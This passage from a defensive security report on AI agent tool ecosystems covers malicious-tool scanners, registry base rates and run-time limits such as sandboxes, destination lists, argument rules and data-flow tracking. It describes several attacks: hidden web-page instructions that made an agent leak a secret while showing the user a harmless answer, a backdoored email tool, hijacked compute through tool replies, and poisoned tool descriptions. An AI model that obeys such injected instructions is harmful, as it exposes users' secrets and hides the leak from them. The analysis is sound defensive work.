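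They tried six security programs, three of them general-purpose. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus products, while Bandit and Semgrep search source code for suspicious patterns. The other three, from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup, were made for agent tools and use language models. The percentages below are averages across the 13 behaviours for malicious tools and across all the repositories for benign ones.

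| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Benign repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

VirusTotal raised no false alarms but found almost nothing. Bandit flagged 86% of the altered tools, but it also flagged 63% of benign repositories, so it would have flagged many of the altered tools before anyone added harmful code.

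The Tencent and AntGroup scanners did worse by this comparison. Each flagged about 37% of the altered tools, and they flagged 38% and 36% of the benign repositories. Adding malicious code to a tool seems to have hardly changed how often they flagged it. The comparison is approximate because a repository can contain several tools, which gives a scanner more code to flag.

Cisco's scanner was much more selective, flagging only 0.6% of benign repositories. It caught 86% of the altered tools that sent their input to an attacker and 80% of those that sent local files, but missed every one that added false records or occupied the graphics chip. A registry concerned mainly with data theft could find it valuable, but would need something else to detect the other behaviours.

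Treating a tool as malicious if any scanner flagged it gave the highest accuracy in the study, 81.4%. But about 86% of the test samples were malicious, so flagging every sample would have been more accurate, at about 86%.

Hu and colleagues suggest comparing each tool's text with its code, since the altered tools kept their original descriptions while their code did something extra. DCIChecker makes this comparison and caught all 40 examples of data leakage that Shi and colleagues constructed to test it. Shi and colleagues did not run it on the *MalTool* samples, so its performance on them is unknown.

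### The scanners that registries use

Some skill marketplaces already scan everything they list. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* that ClawHub runs three scanners, while the much larger SkillsMP runs none. One of ClawHub's scanners, NVIDIA's skillspector, advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it had examined there.

To measure the errors, Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. These are three of the results:

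| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| Cisco skill-scanner with the model Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |

The last, skill-vetter, had the best balance of the six, but it is a community project that none of the marketplaces in the study used. It is itself a skill that guides a coding agent through a review.

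The researchers also read each scanner's reports to find out why it made mistakes. Access to credentials or other local data caused 36% of the findings behind false alarms. For example, one scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it logged in by sending its key to the phone service that had issued it. A mismatch between a skill's stated scope and its behaviour caused another 12%. In 43% of those findings the mismatch was real, but the skill still wasn't malicious. This supports treating a mismatch as a reason to look closer rather than as proof of malice.

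Scanners that used language models often found the malicious part of a skill and let the skill through anyway. Skill-vetter recognised the harmful content but dismissed it in 151 of its 177 misses across three models. The most common reason was that the skill's files contained no program that carried out the harmful instructions. That reasoning makes little sense for skills, since an agent can follow written instructions, and the ClawHavoc skills relied on such instructions.

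The scanners' verdicts could also change between runs. Yang and colleagues ran the scanners three times on public-registry skills that an earlier study had labelled malicious. Tencent's scanner gave inconsistent verdicts for 64.3% of them and skillspector for 57.4%, even though their overall scores were fairly stable. A skill that failed might therefore pass if its publisher submitted the same files again.

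### What the error rates mean for a registry

Test sets contain many malicious tools, but most registries probably contain few. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from public registries. Yang and colleagues later reviewed the 157 and accepted only 95 as malicious, or about one in 1,000 of the original collection. Neither count includes malicious skills that the first study missed.

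Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious, and scans them all with skill-vetter at the error rates above:

100 malicious skills × 93.0% = 93 correct alarms

99,900 harmless skills × 6.3% ≈ 6,294 false alarms

93 ÷ (93 + 6,294) ≈ 1.5% of alarms correct

Reviewers would examine about 69 flagged skills for each malicious one they found. At 15 minutes per skill, they would need about 1,600 hours, and seven malicious skills would remain on the registry. If the registry blocked every flagged skill without review, it would remove more than 6,000 harmless ones.

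The result depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. In February 2026, Koi found that just under 8% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco put the share at roughly 20% in March, which suggests that Cisco used a smaller total for the marketplace. If 8,000 of the 100,000 skills were malicious, the same scanner would raise 7,440 correct alarms and about 5,796 false ones, so more than half would be correct. The scanner could therefore be very useful during a large campaign, even if it wastes reviewers' time when malicious skills are rare.

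A registry can reduce false alarms by choosing a scanner that is stricter about raising alarms, but it will usually miss more malicious skills. Of the 4,000 benign skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026), VirusTotal flagged only four, but it caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones. Sentry's scanner caught 98.4% but flagged 937 benign skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a strict setting, which its developers chose so that each alarm would be worth a person's time. They used it to find 82 skills that hid a malicious payload behind legitimate-looking functions, but that count doesn't show how many such skills the setting missed.

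A false alarm rate of zero in a test doesn't guarantee zero in a registry either. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false alarms on 270 benign skills, a result statistically consistent with a true rate of up to 1.4%. In the example above, that rate would produce about 1,400 false alarms. The researchers also generated the 270 skills themselves, and they acknowledge that skills from real installations would be a harder test.

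Published rates may not carry over to a new collection. When Cisco's skill scanner used a language model, it flagged about 17% of benign skills in Yang and colleagues' test, 37% in *MalSkillBench* and 67% in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), though the tests used different skills, models and settings. At these rates, the registry in the example would get between roughly 17,000 and 67,000 false alarms, so an operator would need to measure the rate on a sample of its own listings before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

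Scanners often disagree about which skills to flag, so running several of them doesn't easily solve the problem. *Context Matters* (2026) compared scanners on skills.sh and found that, of 8,402 skills flagged by at least one, 6,032 were flagged by only one. Requiring two scanners to agree would have cleared those 6,032 skills, but nobody knows how many of them were malicious.

### What a perfect description-code check would miss

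A perfect check of whether a tool's description matches its code would have caught the version of postmark-mcp that copied users' emails, as well as a local weather tool that secretly recorded queries. It would correctly have passed the earlier versions of postmark-mcp, because they matched their description.

A check applies only to the code the inspector examined. For a local tool, a registry can check every release along with its dependencies, and a host can refuse to run any version that hasn't passed. Neither measure works for a remote tool, because its publisher can change the code without the registry or host seeing the change.

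Some tools can become harmful without any change to their code, as LeechHijack's server-supplied questions and the web page linked from AIR's skill showed. An inspector could flag every tool that depends on material someone else can edit, but this would also flag many harmless tools.

A perfect check would also pass a tool that openly declares that it collects too much, such as a weather tool whose description admits to sharing queries with advertisers. If the code does exactly what the description states, then:

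actual effects ⊆ claimed effects

and the tool is consistent. Its publisher could even declare more collection than the code currently performs, since the definition doesn't count unused claims about effects as an inconsistency.

Finding such a tool requires comparing what it collects with what its job needs. A weather tool needs a location and perhaps a time, but not the name of a medical appointment. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) makes a related distinction by measuring a skill's malicious intent separately from how much it can do, because a skill with no harmful purpose can still hold far more authority than is safe.

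This comparison is harder to automate than a description-code check, because what the tool's job requires isn't written anywhere in the tool. The scanners in Yang and colleagues' study often failed at it. For example, one treated an ordinary login as credential theft. A registry could help by asking publishers to justify each piece of data they collect and showing users the answers in plain language. A reviewer could then reject the weather tool's request for the appointment's name but let a calendar tool receive it.

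## Limiting what a permitted tool can do at run time

A host can limit a tool each time it runs, whether or not a scanner approved it before installation. The host can restrict which files and networks the tool reaches, what data the agent sends it and how much work it can cause, without having to decide whether the publisher is malicious.

### Separate sandboxes and credentials

Running each tool in a separate sandbox gives it its own folder, network access and secrets, instead of access to everything the agent has. A sandboxed local weather tool could contact its forecast service but could not open the file that holds the user's email password. The rankaj skill read an agent's credentials file and sent the contents away; a sandbox would have stopped it from reading the file. When a skill consists only of instructions, however, the agent carries them out itself, so the sandbox also has to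 restrict the agent's command line.

Separate credentials set similar limits for online accounts. An agent logs in to a remote server with an access token, which is a temporary credential. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued specifically for it and forbids it to forward a client's token to another service. A malicious weather server therefore could not use the token it receives to log in to an email server that follows the rule.

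Each pass also carries scopes, the list of operations it allows. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends starting with very few scopes and requesting more when the agent first needs them. But if a server does not specify which scopes it needs, the guidance tells clients to request every scope the server lists as supported. The server's publisher writes that list, so if the publisher is malicious, the user may be asked for far more access than the task needs.

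None of this would have stopped postmark-mcp, because sending email was the tool's job. A narrower credential might have limited the harm. If the email service had issued a key that could send only to the company's own customers, the service would have rejected messages to the developer's address, even though his code ran as he intended.

### Lists of network destinations

A destination list names the addresses a tool may contact, and a firewall or similar program outside the tool blocks the rest. Such lists work best when each tool runs in a separate sandbox with its own list. If 20 tools that each need two addresses share one list, every tool can reach up to 40 addresses instead of the two it needs.

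In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested a list of this kind against a malicious web page. When a user asked an agent to summarise the page, the agent's software automatically loaded the page's title, description and text into the model's context. This material contained hidden instructions to send a secret from the context to the researchers' server. The agent did so in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of those the user saw only a harmless answer. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted that server.

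The researchers then tried several defences, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Instructions to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Both instructions and labels | 56.7% |
| Destination list | 0% |

The agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the list of allowed destinations blocked every attempt because it did not depend on the model's judgement. The test was easy, though, because the researchers deliberately chose a destination that no sensible list would include. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could instead use a compromised legitimate site, or one that redirects visitors elsewhere.

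Another of their defences also scored 0%, partly by blocking web addresses that contain words such as "collect". The researchers' address contained that word, so this result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against other attackers. The study used only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and placed the secret directly in its context. The figures for deployed agents could be quite different.

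A destination list would not have caught the blind copies either. Postmark-mcp contacted Postmark's servers, as it was supposed to, and the developer's address was inside the message, so the firewall would have registered only a connection to an approved email service. A destination list is also hard to write for a web search tool, which may need to contact almost any address.

### Rules on arguments and replies

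A host can also check the values in each call. It might let an email tool write only to people in the user's address book, or let a weather tool receive only a city and a time. The second rule would have kept the words "oncology follow-up" from reaching the weather tool's publisher.

Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues introduced in 2025, enforces rules like these. An operator writes conditions on which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, and ordinary software checks every call against them. In the first version of their paper, the rules cut the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading data that contains injected instructions. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These results don't cover tools whose own code is malicious, because the tools in AgentDojo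 work as described.

A rule limiting email recipients could have worked against postmark-mcp only if it was applied at the email service or to the outgoing message, because the agent's call to the tool was legitimate.

Rules can also cover a tool's replies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification lets a server publish an output schema, which defines the format of its replies, and says clients "should" check replies against it. In the specification's example, a weather tool returns a temperature, a humidity and a description of conditions. The description can be any text, so a chemistry question would pass the check unless the host also limited the description to a fixed list of conditions and hid any free text the server sent alongside.

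### Fixing the plan in advance

If an agent decides on its tool calls before it reads any replies, a reply cannot add a new task. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that works this way. One model turns the user's request into a short program that contains the necessary tool calls. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts values from the replies, such as a temperature. Ordinary software runs the program and checks each call against a security policy.

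Under this design, the attacker in LeechHijack would not get an answer to the chemistry question. The program calls the weather tool and treats the result as a forecast, and it has no step for solving a problem and calling the tool again. The user might still get an error or a nonsensical forecast.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The loss is about one in twelve of the tasks the ordinary agent could do:

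(84 − 77) ÷ 84 ≈ 8.3%

The loss is likely to be larger for people whose requests depend on what the agent finds. For example, a request such as "Do whatever the client's email asks" cannot be fully planned until the email is read.

A fixed plan has two weaknesses against malicious tools. First, it doesn't reveal what a tool's code does after a planned call, so an agent that planned to send one invoice would still have sent a blind copy. Second, the planning model has to read the tools' descriptions to know what they do. If the weather tool's description falsely lists the event's name as a required input, the plan may include sending it from the start. The poisoned description in *MCP-ITP* could affect the plan in the same way.

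### Tracking data from source to network call

Data-flow tracking attaches a label to each piece of data and keeps it there as the data moves. One kind of label records who may see the data. If a new text combines pieces a and b, only those allowed to see both may see the result:

readers(a + b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

and the host applies this rule before each call:

send x to d only if d is in readers(x)

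Suppose calendar entries carry a label that permits only the user and the calendar provider to see them. If the agent copies "oncology follow-up" from an entry into a weather request, the label stays with the text, and the host blocks the call because the weather tool's publisher is not a permitted reader.

In that example, however, the agent also learned the city and the time from the calendar, so strict tracking would block them too and the user would get no forecast. Someone has to write an exception for cities and times, or the agent has to ask the user.

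The other kind of label records whether to trust the source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which uses both kinds. FIDES can store an untrusted reply without showing it to the planning model, then have a separate model extract only a limited answer from it. On AgentDojo, its policy checks stopped the attacks, but the number of tasks the agent completed varied with the model.

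Lan and colleagues make the case for tracking with the runs in which the web page told the agent to send the secret in four pieces. The agent still sent something in about 77% of them. A filter that looks for a complete password in each request can miss a four-character piece, but a label showing where the piece came from would still be attached. (Their figures for how much leaked are less reliable. They report leaks within the first three requests in 15.8% of these runs and within the first request alone in 26.3%, which is impossible by their own definition.)

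They propose marking everything from a web page as tainted. Whenever tainted text influences a network request, the agent would block the call, ask the user or log it. They did not build or test this. Tracking that influence would be difficult in an ordinary agent, because the model reads everything in one context and any part may affect what it writes. After reading one web page, the host might have to treat every later call as tainted. CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans.

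All such tracking works only within systems the host controls. Once a remote weather tool has legitimately received a city name, labels can't stop the tool's publisher from storing or selling it.

### Budgets for tokens and calls

A budget caps the tokens, calls or minutes that a task or tool can use. It works well against the tools in *Beyond Max Tokens*, which raised one model's average output from 260 tokens to 81,830. If a company allowed ten times the normal amount, or 2,600 tokens a query, 10,000 attacked queries a day would produce at most 26 million output tokens. At the earlier price of $10 per million, that output would cost $260 a day instead of $8,183.

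The same approach hardly touches LeechHijack. DeepSeek used 113,906 tokens on an average GAIA task, and each stolen question added 8,888. A budget of twice the average would leave this much room:

113,906 ÷ 8,888 ≈ 12.8

A tool could therefore steal 12 answers during an average task without reaching the limit. A lower limit would interrupt the many legitimate tasks that need more than the average.

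Limiting calls to each tool is more precise. If the host allows one weather call per request, LeechHijack can make the agent answer a question but cannot collect the answer through a second call. The same limit would break a legitimate tool that needs a second call to learn which Springfield the user means. Call limits suit simple lookups much better than long workflows. The call limit in *Persistent Billable State* interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows.

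### Pinned versions and renewed approval

Pinning keeps a tool at the version someone approved. The host can store a fingerprint, a short value calculated from the tool's code, dependencies and description. If any of these change, the tool's fingerprint no longer matches the stored one, and the host refuses to run the tool until someone approves the new version.

Pinning postmark-mcp to one of its first fifteen versions would have prevented the blind copies, but anyone who first installed it after 17 September would have pinned a malicious version. Renewed approval helps only if the person examines the change. That would have been easy here, because comparing the two versions would have shown a single added line with an unfamiliar address, but most updates are much longer.

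Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies software that sits between agents and MCP servers, compares each tool's schema with an approved baseline, and rates the severity of any change. This could catch a weather tool that adds an input field for the name of the user's appointment. It would not have caught postmark-mcp, because the added line did not change the tool's input fields. For a remote tool, the host can fingerprint only the description.

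Pinning also delays security fixes. A company that takes a month to approve each update runs known flaws for up to a month.

### Records of what each tool caused

A useful record links each model call to the tool reply that prompted it, the tokens it used and the agent's next call. In the LeechHijack example, the record would show that the weather tool returned a chemistry question, that the model used thousands of tokens in response, and that the answer went back to the same tool. Someone could then identify the tool and remove it, although the record wouldn't prevent the first theft.

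Assigning costs to tools takes some care. If a tool returns 1,000 tokens after the third of 20 model calls, the model may process them again in each of the remaining 17:

17 × 1,000 = 17,000 tokens

A simple log would show higher costs for whichever tools the agent used later. Finding the tool responsible requires a log of how long each reply stays in the context. The log should also include the tool descriptions the model received, because the poisoned tool in *MCP-ITP* never runs.

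The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol documents a standard way to attach trace identifiers to requests, so an operator can match the records of an agent, a server and other services to the same task (*Key Changes*, 2026). A malicious server can still leave its own records incomplete, so the host has to keep a separate log of what it sent and received.

### The limits tested against the cases

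The cases below are the blind copies, the stolen answers, the series of pointless calls, the medical appointment that an agent disclosed to a weather tool, and the poisoned description that led an agent to alter a private key.

| Limit | Postmark-mcp | LeechHijack | Pointless calls | Appointment | *MCP-ITP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and separate credentials | No, unless the email key restricts recipients | Local tools only, if the sandbox cuts off the attacker's server | No, the tool only returns text | No, the agent sends the data | Yes, if the file-writing tool cannot reach keys |
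| Destination list | No, the copy goes through the approved service | Local tools only | No, the tool needs no new destination | No, the weather server is approved | No, the damage is on the user's machine |
| Argument rules | Only at the email service, because the agent's call is honest | Partly, if the tool accepts only place names | Yes, by refusing long lists, but the task may fail | Yes, if the tool accepts only a city and time | Yes, if the rules protect key files |
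| Fixed plan | No, the tool's code adds the copy | Yes, the plan has no step for the question | Yes, but the user may get no result | Not if the description shapes the plan | Not if the description shapes the plan |
| Data-flow tracking | No, the message has already reached the tool | Only if untrusted replies cannot prompt new calls | Only if untrusted replies cannot prompt new calls | Yes, the calendar label blocks the call | Only if the host also labels descriptions untrusted |
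| Budget | No, it is one ordinary call | Limits repeated theft, not one question | Yes, it caps the cost | No, the call is short | No, one call is enough |
| Pinned version | Yes, if the user pinned a clean version | No, the questions come from a server | Only if a pinned local tool turns bad in an update | Only if the field appears in an update | Only if the description changes later |
| Records | In the email service's log, not the agent's | Yes, afterwards | Yes, afterwards | Yes, afterwards | Yes, if they include descriptions |

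Most of the limits do not catch postmark-mcp, even though it was the simplest of these attacks. Its blind copy happened entirely between an approved tool and an approved service, while the more elaborate attacks have to send something through the agent, where the host can check it.

Argument rules help to some extent in every column, which is more than their place in the research might suggest. In several columns, though, they help only if someone thought of the right rule beforehand.

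### What the July 2026 revision of MCP requires

The tools page of the July 2026 specification, from Model Context Protocol, divides the security duties as follows:

| Servers must | Clients should |
|---|---|
| Validate all inputs | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations |
| Implement access controls | Show the user a tool's inputs before sending them |
| Limit the rate of calls | Validate results before the model reads them |
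| Sanitise outputs | Set time limits on calls |
| | Log tool use |

The mandatory duties in this table fall on servers, which makes sense if the danger is a careless server or an abusive client. But when the server's publisher is the attacker, the attacker is responsible for sanitising the output. The checks that could protect the user are left to the client, and a client that omits all of them still conforms to the specification. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol listed the same server duties, so the newer revision did not change this division of duties.

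The revision did make remote calls easier to control. According to the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), each request sent over HTTP must now include the method and the tool's name in its headers, the short fields before the main content. A gateway can therefore count calls or refuse particular tools without reading the rest of the request. This helps enforce budgets and lists of permitted tools, but the name "send_email" does not reveal the recipient. A server can designate some arguments to appear in headers too, but the specification advises against this for sensitive data, and a dishonest server is unlikely to designate the revealing ones. Local servers that exchange text directly with the host don't use these headers at all.

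Tool lists now also come with an expiry time, five minutes in the specification's example. The client can reuse its copy until it expires, then compare the next copy with the last. The rules on tools do not require the client to ask the user again if something has changed. Servers "should" announce changes to the list, but only to clients that have subscribed.

Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. Akamai, which sells security services, made a similar point about the draft. Their main concern is the removal of sessions, which used to connect a series of requests. Servers must now rely on text identifiers that the agent returns, like the one for the shopping basket. Kale warns that anyone who can read or plant that text can use it as a credential.

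This concern applies only to servers that accept the identifier as proof of who is calling. The Model Context Protocol guidance forbids servers with login controls from doing this and requires them to verify every request. The concern is justified for servers without a login, which have no other way to recognise their users. The wider argument is also sound, because a rule in a specification has no effect until developers implement it.

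### Who can apply each limit

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks on MCP systems by where they could be stopped. It uses six layers: the model provider, the host application, the client software, the server, the network, and the registries and supply chain. It assigns each attack a primary layer, the earliest point with enough authority and information to prevent it, and a secondary layer as a fallback.

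The host has been described as the last programmable control point before a tool runs, with access to the tool's schema, the agent's intended action and the state of the system. That would make it the natural place for argument rules, data-flow tracking, budgets and renewed approval. Destination lists can be enforced in the network, where a tool cannot switch them off. Registries can preserve old versions of tools and publish their fingerprints. Safeguards in the server layer do little against a malicious publisher, who controls that layer.

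Rostamzadeh and colleagues mapped existing academic and commercial defences onto these layers and found that most concentrated on tools, with persistent gaps at the host, in the network and in the supply chain. Most of the limits in this section would have to operate at the host or in the network. The researchers assigned the layers by reasoning about who controls what and did not test how well each defence works, so their map shows where protection is missing but not how much adding any particular defence would help.

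An individual user can do little about most of these gaps. Someone using a commercial chat program can decline to install a tool, but usually cannot add a destination list or a data label that the program doesn't support. A company that runs its own agents has much more choice.

### What the limits cost

Approval prompts are easy to build, but they take up the user's attention. If an agent makes 100 outgoing calls a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, a user asked about every call would approve about 10,000 of them, over 100 days, for each one they should refuse. At ten seconds each, that takes nearly 28 hours. Lan and colleagues add that users usually cannot tell whether a request for, say, a "connectivity verification" is legitimate. Prompts make more sense for rare and serious actions, such as a first email to an unfamiliar address.

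Automatic rules avoid the prompts but block legitimate work when they are wrong. A rule that allows email only to people in the address book stops the user from writing to a new client, and a strict data label stops a useful forecast. Failures in the controls themselves also block legitimate work. Microsoft requires every component of its gateway to refuse a call if an error occurs. This is safer than letting the call through, but a fault in the gateway can then stop every agent behind it.

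Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. An agent with 20 tools and five input fields per tool has 100 fields to consider, and the right value for each may depend on the task. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that writing policies burdens users. The Progent paper also tries having a language model write the rules from the user's request, which saves work but relies again on a model that can make mistakes or read a misleading description.

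Run-time limits are easiest to apply to tools with narrow jobs. A weather tool needs one destination, two input fields, one call and a few hundred tokens. A developer could write those limits in an afternoon, and they would block most of what a malicious local version could do. A general web browser or command-line tool has no comparable set of normal values, so an operator has to rely more on separate accounts, disposable machines and keeping private data out of the same task.
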